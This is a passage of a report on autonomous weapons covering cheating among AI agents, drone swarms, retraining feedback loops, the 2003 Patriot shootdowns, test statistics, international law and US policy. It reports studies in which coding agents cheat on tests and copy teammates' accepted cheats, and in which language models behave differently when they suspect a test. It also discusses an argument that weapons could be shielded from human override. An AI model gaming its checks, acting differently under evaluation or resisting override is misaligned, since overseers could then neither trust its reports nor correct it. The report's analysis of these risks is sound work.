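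Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Its agents cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

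Catching a cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents later shown the cheats also cheated. Telling agents that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a method, which would explain why even rejected cheats spread.

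Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Some of that gap could be because some problems were easier to cheat on, but the experiments that changed only the label avoid this weakness.

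When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent. In a separate team experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent did if the check had already accepted the cheat.

The effect was limited and fairly short-lived. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat did cheat more on a new problem within the same conversation, but most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Using fresh agents may therefore remove much of the problem.

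Small image recognisers can't copy one another in this way. A frozen recogniser has no record of its teammates' work, and another drone's strike changes its answer only if engineers have connected the two. The experiments are more relevant to language models that plan missions and read a shared log, as agents in the Pentagon's Agent Network project might. A log entry that marks a strike on a civilian lorry as "successful" would resemble an accepted cheat. An order to destroy three launchers in a valley that contains none would resemble the faulty test, because an agent couldn't complete it honestly. Every task in the study was a programming problem, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often planning agents would copy an unlawful strike.

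### Swarms and faulty members

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another without a pilot for each. Its behaviour can be emergent, meaning it results from how the drones interact and is not in any single drone's instructions. Suppose each drone follows the rule "join an attack if two neighbours are attacking". A drone tested alone would never attack under this rule. In a dense swarm, two drones that mistook the same lorry for a target would draw in a third, and the three could draw in many more. If drones with the same software flew further apart, few would have two attacking neighbours, and the attack would probably not spread.

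Swarms reported in combat are still small. In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War described Russian drones flying in groups of up to six. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers. People chose the target area, and the drones determined which would strike first. The ICRC already lists swarm technology among the developments that could erode existing legal limits.

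A swarm also has to cope with members that send false data because of damage, jamming or capture. If five drones estimate the distance to a vehicle as 98, 100, 101, 103 and 400 metres, the average is about 160 metres, but the median, or middle value, is 101. One bad sensor therefore does little harm if the swarm uses the median.

A faulty drone that sends different data to different teammates is harder to handle than one that sends them all the same wrong data. In 1982 the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that, without signed messages, a group can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty. A group therefore needs at least four units to tolerate one faulty unit. Digital signatures relax this limit because they let units prove who sent what.

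These methods work only if most members are right. If four of five drones share a blind spot, the median will be wrong, and the one drone with the correct answer will look faulty. Identifying the faulty member is also not enough if nobody can act on it. Vaid reports that Paglieri and colleagues observed a research swarm in 2026 in which agents reported a cheat to the others but lacked the tools to stop it spreading.

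### Retraining on mistaken strikes

Retraining can spread one drone's mistake to a whole fleet, including drones that had no contact with it. Suppose an army's training set contains 1,000 pictures of a common farm lorry, and someone has wrongly labelled 50 of them "rocket launcher". When a well-calibrated recogniser sees this lorry in an ordinary view, it will give it about a 5 per cent chance of being a launcher. Over a month, odd angles and bad light produce some much higher scores, and the drones destroy 200 of the lorries.

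The software files each picture under the label that triggered the strike. The training set now has 1,200 pictures of the lorry, 250 of them labelled "rocket launcher", so after retraining the score for an ordinary view rises to about 21 per cent. After another 200 wrongful strikes, 450 of the 1,400 pictures have that label, and the score rises to 32 per cent. A drone with a 25 per cent firing threshold now attacks an ordinary-looking lorry that it would not have attacked two months earlier.

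The example assumes that the army keeps no pictures of the lorries its drones spared. Those pictures, if labelled correctly, would lower the score again. But a one-way drone without a radio link sends back no pictures, so any footage of its mission has to come from other aircraft, which may film only the strikes.

Kronshtadt's Mushtra-E retraining system already has the basic structure of this loop, although it checks the images first. No public report describes a weapon going wrong in this way, and Vaid also leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a training set would do lasting damage.

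An army can break the loop by leaving a strike out of the training data until someone has confirmed the target from evidence other than the drone's own label. It can also test each new version on a fixed set of pictures that people labelled independently. Both safeguards slow retraining, which is a drawback when the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

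The best-documented failures of a highly automated weapon in a network are those of Patriot, an American air defence system, during the invasion of Iraq. Machine learning did not cause them, because engineers wrote Patriot's rules for classifying targets. But they show how a broad target profile, missing information and a misunderstood order can together cause a weapon to fail.

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The classification rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado matched them.

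An electronic identification system, in which friendly aircraft answer coded radio signals, should have prevented the mistake. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure its crew had no warning of. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification mode. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

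The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

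After this, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before a launch. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how that precaution contributed to the next shootdown. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and helped investigate both shootdowns.

On 2 April, radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as an incoming ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's own radar apparently picked up a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The jet's pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

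*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had trusted the system without question, as the Army had trained them to do.

In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. He destroyed the radar, but nobody died.

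The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called an unacceptable rate. The other nine engagements were against real ballistic missiles and were largely successful. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that the coalition flew 41,000 aircraft sorties and deployed some 60 Patriot units during the campaign. Patriot radars could therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and friendly flights outnumbered the enemy missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one. As with false alarms on a road with few military vehicles, even a very low error rate meant that a high share of the targets were wrong.

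After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. They did not fire again. The restriction would probably have left too little time to stop a ballistic missile, but Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to intercept. Friendly fire in air defence has continued with other systems. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* covers the Navy's findings on a December 2024 case.

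### Fast interaction with opposing systems

Weapons also react to enemy weapons, which run software that the designers on the other side have never seen. There is no well-documented case of two sides' autonomous weapons driving each other out of control, so writers on the subject usually use the stock market as an example.

On 6 May 2010 the main American share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the regulators' explanation. Traders were already nervous when a large investor started selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much for long, bought many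 of the contracts sold early on.

These programs soon began passing the contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although there were few real buyers. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, so the crash could happen without any of them behaving unusually. The regulators' account is disputed, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with market manipulation that may have contributed to the crash.

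Even very simple software can create a similar feedback loop between weapons. Suppose two sides each have software that answers an attack by launching 20 per cent more drones than the enemy just did. An initial attack of ten drones grows to about 62 after ten replies. The two governments have ten days to talk if each reply takes a day, but less than two minutes if each takes ten seconds. If both sides' software instead sends 20 per cent fewer drones, the attack shrinks to about one drone after ten replies. Designers can choose this restrained response only for their own side.

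The market recovered after the exchange automatically paused futures trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Scharre points out that war has no referee who can call a time-out. Militaries also can't undo a strike the way exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

Pauses carry their own risk when many systems pause at once. Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically as prices fell, leaving so few buyers that some shares sold for a penny. If every air defence battery stopped firing on the same warning sign, an enemy missile could get through, as one might have after Patriot lost its authority to fire.

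### Tight coupling and cross-checking

Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to argue that some failures of this kind are inevitable. Complex systems contain more possible interactions than anyone can test, and given enough use, even a very unlikely combination of faults will eventually occur. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before people can understand it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a leaking seal set off a chain of failures and automatic responses within 13 seconds, and the operators took more than two hours to find a valve that had stuck open.

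Unlike power stations, weapons face an enemy who is looking for ways to make them fail, and any flaw in their software is in every copy. Scharre therefore concludes that an army should consider the damage that all its weapons of one type could do before anyone stopped them, as well as the chance that a single weapon fails. By this measure, a fleet of autonomous weapons could be more dangerous than a fleet under human control, even if it made fewer mistakes.

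The argument does not show how often such accidents will happen, and some organisations have managed complex, dangerous systems very well. Hawley cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, whose crews stay wary and catch small errors early, though he did not think Patriot units met that standard. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks for earlier causes of military accidents, in how armed forces buy and develop software. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 study by the American research organisation CNA, argued that common fears about these weapons ignore the larger military process around them, and rated the resulting risk as low. That argument is weaker for a drone that nobody can recall after launch.

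Networks also catch errors. A second radar can show that a supposed missile is flying like an aircraft, and a drone on the far side of a lorry may see a red cross painted on it. The Defense Science Board found that American air defence systems were far from sharing and matching their data properly, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It recommended both better connections and more control by operators.

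The two Patriot shootdowns show when each argument holds. More information from the network would probably have saved the Tornado, because other units had evidence the battery lacked and the crew had a minute to use it. In the F/A-18's case, the network carried a false track and an ambiguous order to launchers that fired automatically, so nothing checked either in time. Cross-checking works if the other units have independent evidence, there is time to compare it, and the weapons hold fire when the evidence conflicts. A swarm of identical drones that strike as soon as one of them reports a target meets none of these conditions.

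The consequences of holding fire on conflicting evidence depend on the mission. Drones searching a town for vehicles lose some targets, but they can often look for them again. A ship under missile attack may have only a few seconds to respond, and if its two radars give conflicting readings, a missile could sink it while it waits for a third reading.

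## Predictability, testing and legal review

Designers can guard against a shared blind spot or a misunderstood order only if someone has foreseen it. An army therefore needs to know how often a weapon goes wrong and in what circumstances. Predictability is how well users can foresee what the weapon will do in the conditions it will meet. A weapon can be reliable without being predictable, or the reverse.

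### Reliable but unpredictable, predictable but unreliable

Suppose an army has two drones that hunt tanks. The first attacks the wrong object on 20 of every 100 flights, always because it mistakes an excavator for a tank. It is unreliable, but a commander who keeps it away from quarries and building sites will see almost no wrong strikes.

The second drone attacks the wrong object on only two flights in every 1,000, and nobody has worked out why. If the cause was random noise in the sensor, the drone will make about two more mistakes in the next 1,000 flights. If the cause was a kind of roof that is rare in this region but common in the next town, it could make hundreds. The commander cannot tell which, so the drone's low error rate here is a poor guide to its error rate in the next town.

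Wood's hypothetical drone that mistakes brooms for rifles is like the first of these, since its users know it makes this mistake. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood also argues that reliable anti-tank weapons will make fairly predictable mistakes, because the objects they wrongly hit will match the target profile. This holds for a profile an engineer can read, such as a range of engine sounds, because the engineer can list the tractors whose engines fall within it, but not for a learned profile, whose boundary nobody can read. A low error rate can even make a learned profile's remaining mistakes harder to predict, because testers have fewer of them to study.

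### The argument that unpredictable weapons are indiscriminate

The ICRC argues that some autonomous weapons are too unpredictable to be lawful anywhere. It says the ban on indiscriminate weapons requires users to be able to direct a weapon at a military objective and limit its effects. In its view, users who cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's output can do neither, so using the weapon is "tantamount to blind firing". It concludes that existing law prohibits such weapons, but it wants a treaty that prohibits them expressly.

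The ICRC thinks the ban is likely to cover complex swarms with emergent behaviour, as well as weapons that learn in use, because users can know only the probabilities of what a swarm will do.

The ICRC uses an ordinary guided bomb to show what understanding a weapon involves. A commander has to know whether the bomb follows a satellite signal or a laser beam, because an enemy can fake the signal or block the beam with smoke. For an autonomous weapon, the commander would similarly need to know about its sensors and target profile, and how darkness, weather and deception affect it. A commander's ignorance can also make an attack unlawful even if the weapon is lawful. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing what, besides enemy military vehicles, could trigger it in that place.

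### Whether knowing the odds is enough

Armies already use weapons whose effects they know only as probabilities. Gunners can't say where a particular artillery shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter around the aim point, and the law accepts this uncertainty. The ICRC therefore can't reject swarms merely because their users can predict the effects only as probabilities.

Shells and target-recognition software go wrong in different ways. Most shells that miss land near the aim point, so a gunner can protect a school by aiming further from it. The scatter depends mainly on the gun, the range and the weather, and an army can measure it at home. A drone that searches for targets may strike anything that resembles one, anywhere in its search area. To estimate the risk to a school bus, its users need to know how often the software mistakes buses of that type for targets in similar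 light and from a similar angle. The ICRC's wording allows for this difference, because it describes the probabilities for swarms as "tied to anticipated environmental inputs". Knowing the error rates is enough if they were measured in conditions like those of the attack and are low enough.

The demand that users be able to explain a weapon's output is the weakest part of the ICRC's argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, adds that the explanations that learned systems produce are usually simplified, may leave out vital information, and take time that soldiers may not have. Still, understanding a weapon lets people predict how it will behave in untested conditions. An engineer who knows that a bomb follows a laser beam can work out without a trial that smoke is a problem.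 Users who don't understand a weapon depend entirely on trials, so they need many more of them.

### Predictability as one risk among several

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban on unpredictable weapons needs a threshold. They also treat it as one risk factor among several. Their framework, adapted from the UN's climate panel, combines the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the measures that limit the harm. A very unpredictable weapon, or part of one, might be acceptable if it could do only negligible harm. For example, a drone that dodges at random is harder to shoot down, and its users don't need to predict its path if they know what it will hit.

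Blanchard and colleagues rate each risk by severity and likelihood. In their illustrative grid, a "serious" harm is a negligible risk if its likelihood is below 20 per cent, and a high risk if its likelihood is between 20 and 40 per cent. These bands are too wide for weapons, since few people would call a one-in-ten chance of serious harm to civilians negligible.

Their adjustment for weak evidence is more useful. If assessors put the likelihood of mistaken targeting below 20 per cent but have little evidence for that estimate, they may treat it like a well-supported estimate of 20 to 40 per cent. On the grid, this raises the rating of a serious harm from negligible to high. The adjustment supports part of the ICRC's case, because evidence is weak for any estimate of how often an unpredictable weapon will do harm.

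Blanchard and colleagues would weigh a weapon's military usefulness against the legal principles it puts at risk, while the ICRC treats the ban on indiscriminate weapons as absolute. The ICRC's reading of the law is better, because the rule has no exception for useful weapons. But the ICRC would ban only weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, so it also needs a threshold for what counts as sufficient.

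### Frozen models and weapons that keep learning

A frozen model avoids part of the ICRC's objection, because testers can measure its behaviour before launch and know that the software will not change afterwards. However, they cannot test every image it might receive. Even an eight-by-eight image in which each pixel is either black or white has more than 18 quintillion possible versions. Testers can only try a sample and estimate how the model will perform on similar images.

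Hua defends weapons that learn while in use. She accepts that they are hard to predict and understand, but argues that they might comply with international humanitarian law better than weapons under human control, because they can process more information and find options that people overlook. Her main example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and discovered unconventional strategies.

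Hua builds on a standard proposed by the legal scholar Alan Schuller, under which a weapon is lawful if its users can reasonably predict that it will comply with IHL, even if they cannot predict the rest of its behaviour. She adds that designers should go beyond this minimum and make compliance as likely as is feasible.

Schuller's standard depends on the difference between predicting a result and predicting an action. A spectator can be sure that AlphaGo Zero will beat an amateur without being able to predict its next move, and a commander might know that a weapon will strike only lawful targets without knowing which ones. But testers can count wins in Go because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and no one can score proportionality so easily. AlphaGo Zero also learned before its matches, so it is better evidence for systems that are trained and then frozen than for systems that learn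 in use.

Hua argues that the law could even require a weapon to be protected from human override. In her example, a weapon plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians, but a supervisor intervenes and chooses target Y because it seems more clearly lawful. Hua writes that Y leads to fewer than ten deaths, but that would make the supervisor right, and her argument works only if Y kills more than ten. Even then, she assumes that the weapon forecasts harm better than the supervisor does, which would have to be established by testing. If the weapon keeps learning after the tests, the results will be for an earlier version.

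Some learning during use is easier to defend. For example, a drone could learn in flight how a damaged propeller affects its steering while its target profile stays fixed. Schuller's standard would allow this because it requires reasonable predictability only for behaviour that affects compliance with IHL.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers show a recogniser *n* civilian vehicles and it never flags one as military. If its true false-alarm rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Testers commonly rule out any rate that would give a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Since e^(−*pn*) falls to 0.05 when *pn* is about 3, they can rule out only rates above about 3/*n*.

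The last column of the table applies this to the town far from the front, where ten vehicles in 10,000 are military and the recogniser detects 95 per cent of them.

| Clean trials | Highest false-alarm rate not ruled out | Share of alarms correct in the town at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90% |

A recogniser can classify 300 vehicles without a mistake and still be wrong about ten of every eleven vehicles it flags in the town. To show that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without an error. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

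A team making 20 live flights a day would take more than four years to complete 30,000. Photographs are much faster to collect, but they have to be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 images in about 17 minutes. If the film shows only 60 vehicles, the testers have closer to 60 trials, which leaves a failure rate of 5 per cent possible.

The limit also applies only to the conditions the trials sampled. Suppose all 30,000 trials took place in clear weather, but one mission in ten is foggy. The trials set no limit on failures in fog, so the failure rate across all missions could be as high as 10 per cent. If the testers had included fog in the right proportion, 3,000 trials would have been foggy, and the limit for fog alone would be 0.1 per cent.

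A commander who wants the stricter limit for every set of conditions needs separate trials for each set. Four seasons, four types of terrain, four levels of light and four camera angles make 256 combinations. Testing each combination 30,000 times would take nearly 7.7 million trials.

Random sampling also does not protect against an enemy who looks for failures. A paint pattern that confuses the recogniser might not appear in a million ordinary photographs, but an enemy who discovered it could put it on every vehicle. Testers can look for such weaknesses by choosing the hardest cases they can think of. This finds faults faster than random trials, but it does not give a failure rate, because the cases are not typical.

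When people share control with a weapon, its performance also depends on them. Hua recommends testing each battlefield scenario with different operators, because some will trust the machine when it is plainly wrong, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, and others will override it when it is right.

Retraining changes the model's fitted numbers, so testers can't use the old trials to claim a limit of 3/*n* for the new version. Those trials still provide some evidence, since the new version will usually give the same answers as the old one. An army that retrained every week and ran 30,000 fresh trials on each version would need more than 1.5 million trials a year.

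Testing many versions also makes it more likely that an unreliable one will pass. A version that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. If an army tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one will pass is 64 per cent. Engineers who retrain after each failure and stop at the first clean record should therefore be less confident in that record than the formula suggests.

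### Simulation, proofs and monitors

Simulation makes 30,000 trials practical, and it can include weather and camera angles that testers would wait months to find. But a run without failures in a simulator limits only the failure rate in the simulator. Suppose engineers repeat 300 of the simulated flights with real drones, and the results match every time. By the same 3/*n* rule, simulation and reality could still disagree on up to 1 per cent of flights. The combined limit on the real failure rate is therefore about 1 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the small number of real flights. The real flights must also cover the conditions that matter.

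Formal verification replaces trials with a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified for every input in a defined set. It is well suited to the hand-written parts of a weapon's software. Engineers could prove, for example, that the software never sends a firing command after a set time or when the drone's measured position is outside a boundary. The proof would not cover a faulty clock or a false satellite signal.

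Engineers can also prove some things about learned recognisers. For example, they can prove that no small change in pixel brightness would change the label a recogniser gives a particular photograph. They can't prove that a recogniser will never flag a civilian vehicle, and more efficient proof methods wouldn't help, because nobody can write a mathematical definition of every image that shows one.

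Run-time monitoring uses a separate program, such as the X-62A's safety trip, to check conditions during the mission and step in if they fall outside the tested range. In the fog example, suppose a monitor detects fog in 95 per cent of foggy missions and prevents a strike. Only 0.5 per cent of all missions would then go ahead in untested fog, so the highest possible failure rate would drop from about 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Keeping the weapon in conditions where its test results apply is probably the best use of a monitor. This works for conditions that instruments can measure, such as visibility, altitude and time since launch, but no instrument can measure whether the people in a street are civilians.

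### Systems that suspect a test

Tests are informative only if a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. A frozen recogniser does this if the test pictures are like those it receives in use, because it calculates a score from the pixels and has no concept of a test. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that advanced language models often suspect they are being tested.

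Testers can't assume that a model behaves the same way when it suspects a test, since a single sentence about alignment testing changed which factors mattered most to the models in Chupilkin's experiment. Suppose a model completes 30,000 trials without failure but suspects a test in 96 per cent of them. Only the other 1,200 trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and its failure rate in those conditions could still be 0.25 per cent. Even this calculation assumes that the testers can tell whenever the model suspects a test.

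The problem matters for models that plan attacks or direct drones. It is no reason to doubt the test results of a simple image recogniser, although a recogniser can still fail if its test pictures were unlike those it is used on.

### Legal review under Article 36

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so they need test results for those conditions. The ICRC argues that they must also be able to understand, predict and explain what the weapon does.

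The Protocol does not say how to carry out a review or what evidence is enough, and it does not require states to publish the results. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that Article 36 is currently suitable for checking compliance with rules on autonomous weapons, because it has so little content. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Protocol, so the duty covers the drones they are fielding, but outsiders generally cannot check whether either has done a review or how thorough it was.

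The ICRC says that a state must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. Retraining a recogniser almost always changes how it classifies some objects. On a strict reading, an army that retrains its drones every week would need a new legal review every week, while a loose reading would let a weapon change gradually until its behaviour was no longer what lawyers had reviewed.

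One practical answer is for lawyers to approve a range of changes in advance. They could approve the categories of target, the places of use, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and a fixed set of independently labelled pictures for testing each version. A version that stayed within these limits could go into use without a new review, but adding a new category of target would require one. The US Food and Drug Administration already authorises some changes to medical software in this way.

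This could have caught the problem in the earlier example of the farm lorry, whose score as a "rocket launcher" rose from 5 to 21 per cent after one retraining, but only if the test set included such lorries. Engineers would also have to replace the test pictures regularly, because a model that they keep adjusting to pass the same test will eventually perform better on those pictures than in the real world.

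### American testing rules in 2026

The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policies. Its main rules on autonomy are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, a directive that the department first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive covers design, testing, fielding and use. According to a department summary, every weapon needs extensive testing and review, and autonomous weapons also need a review by senior officials before development and deployment.

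Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision exempted supervised autonomous weapons from the senior review if they defend unmanned vehicles and target equipment, not people. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn said this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The exemption covers only this extra review, so the weapons must still be tested.

The directive also requires new testing if a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. This is sensible because old trials do not establish the failure rate of a new version, but retesting becomes expensive when updates are frequent. Outsiders can't tell how the Pentagon handles this in practice, because the department has said little about how it has applied the directive and to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

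The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline fell on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it or what a new version would require. Congress was working on its own rules by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

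A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Hegseth to warn against a hasty revision of the 2023 directive. Gallego described the directive as ensuring that weapons function as intended, operate within a limited area, allow their users to stop them and withstand enemy manipulation. The memorandum is meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Gallego feared that this would shorten testing.

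The letter also warns that an enemy might trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country to get that country's government to restrict or close American bases. Average failure rates don't measure this risk. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed it, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

Engineers can deploy software faster without testing it less, because automated tests can run every time they change it. The Pentagon is also trying to speed up software development in general. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September, though it is unclear whether the guidance covers weapons. Hegseth's January memorandum allows 30 days for adopting a new AI model. Testers would have to run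 1,000 independent trials a day to complete 30,000 in that period, leaving no time to fix a fault and start again.

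## The comparison with human soldiers

Thousands of trials without a failure can show that a weapon rarely fails, but not whether soldiers would fail less often at the same task. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who proposed the ethical governor, expects that machines will eventually fail less often than soldiers. He gave his reasons in a 2010 article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*.

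### Arkin's argument

Arkin argues that soldiers who are afraid, angry or worn down by combat sometimes break the laws of war and misread what is in front of them. Designers can build a machine without these emotions, so it need not make the mistakes they cause. If it makes fewer mistakes overall, using it in place of soldiers would save civilian lives. Arkin calls this goal "worth pursuing vigorously". He doesn't expect perfect machines, and he wrote that it was too early to tell whether his own project would succeed.

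The law requires attackers to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm where feasible, so a commander who had a machine known to make fewer mistakes might be obliged to use it. Wood reaches that conclusion about the drone in his command centre example.

Arkin lists advantages besides calm. A robot can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain, because it doesn't have to protect itself. It may have better sensors than a person and combine more reports in the time available. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress use new information only in ways that fit what they already believe. This may have contributed to an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot could also watch the soldiers beside it and report any crimes they commit.

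Most of these advantages don't require a machine to choose the target. The operator of a remotely controlled drone is in no danger from the people on the screen and can use the same sensors, and an unarmed robot can report a crime. Autonomy itself adds speed and takes the final decision away from people who may be angry or biased.

Removing emotion from the weapon does not remove the decisions people make before launch. Arkin's own list of reasons why people kill civilians includes revenge, punishing a population and gaining a military advantage, and a commander can pursue the last two calmly. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, people had reportedly chosen fuel tanks as a type of target, and an emotionless weapon would carry out such a policy very consistently. Moffett (2026) argues in *Faster, not wiser* that treating all fuel containers as targets is probably a war crime.

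### What soldiers in Iraq reported

Arkin's main evidence is a 2006 US Army mental health survey, the first in its series to ask about conduct towards civilians. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that a team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had unnecessarily damaged property or hit or kicked a civilian. Those with high levels of anger or combat exposure were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels.

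The attitudes were worse than the reported behaviour. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of all respondents thought troops should treat every civilian as an insurgent. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops with such thoughts had not acted on them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who reported mistreating civilians.

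The overall figure of 10 per cent looks too low. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports from the same survey that 173 soldiers, or 13 per cent, had needlessly damaged property. Even if no Marines had done so, those soldiers would make up almost 10 per cent of everyone surveyed, and the overall figure also counts people who had only hit or kicked a civilian, but neither account explains the difference.

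The surveys give good reason to believe that misconduct was common and that heavy combat made it more likely, but they are poor evidence of how often soldiers shoot the wrong person. The questions about respondents' own conduct covered insults, blows and damage to property, and respondents decided for themselves what had been "necessary". The results also count people who had done something at least once, not the share of encounters that went wrong. An attack drone's test results include nothing comparable to the 10 per cent, because a drone can't punch or kick people.

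Warner and colleagues also found that soldiers' behaviour can change quickly. In the winter of 2007–08, commanders in an American brigade in Iraq led their troops in 60 to 90 minutes of discussion about battlefield ethics, using clips from war films. The researchers compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it.

| Soldiers who reported | Before training | After training |
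|---|---|---|
| Needlessly damaging property | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Needlessly hitting or kicking a civilian | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Seeing a comrade mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Being willing to report such a comrade | 36.0% | 58.9% |

Chance could explain the fall in hitting and kicking, but probably not the other changes. This wasn't a randomised trial, and some soldiers may simply have learned which answers their commanders wanted, though the surveys were anonymous. Misconduct in the wider army rose with time in Iraq, so experience alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

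A machine that beats untrained soldiers might therefore lose to soldiers who have had an hour and a half of training. Armies can also let their standards fall. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme from 2022 that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. If machines are compared with whatever an army does now, they look better when the army neglects its soldiers' training and planning.

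### The Kabul drone strike

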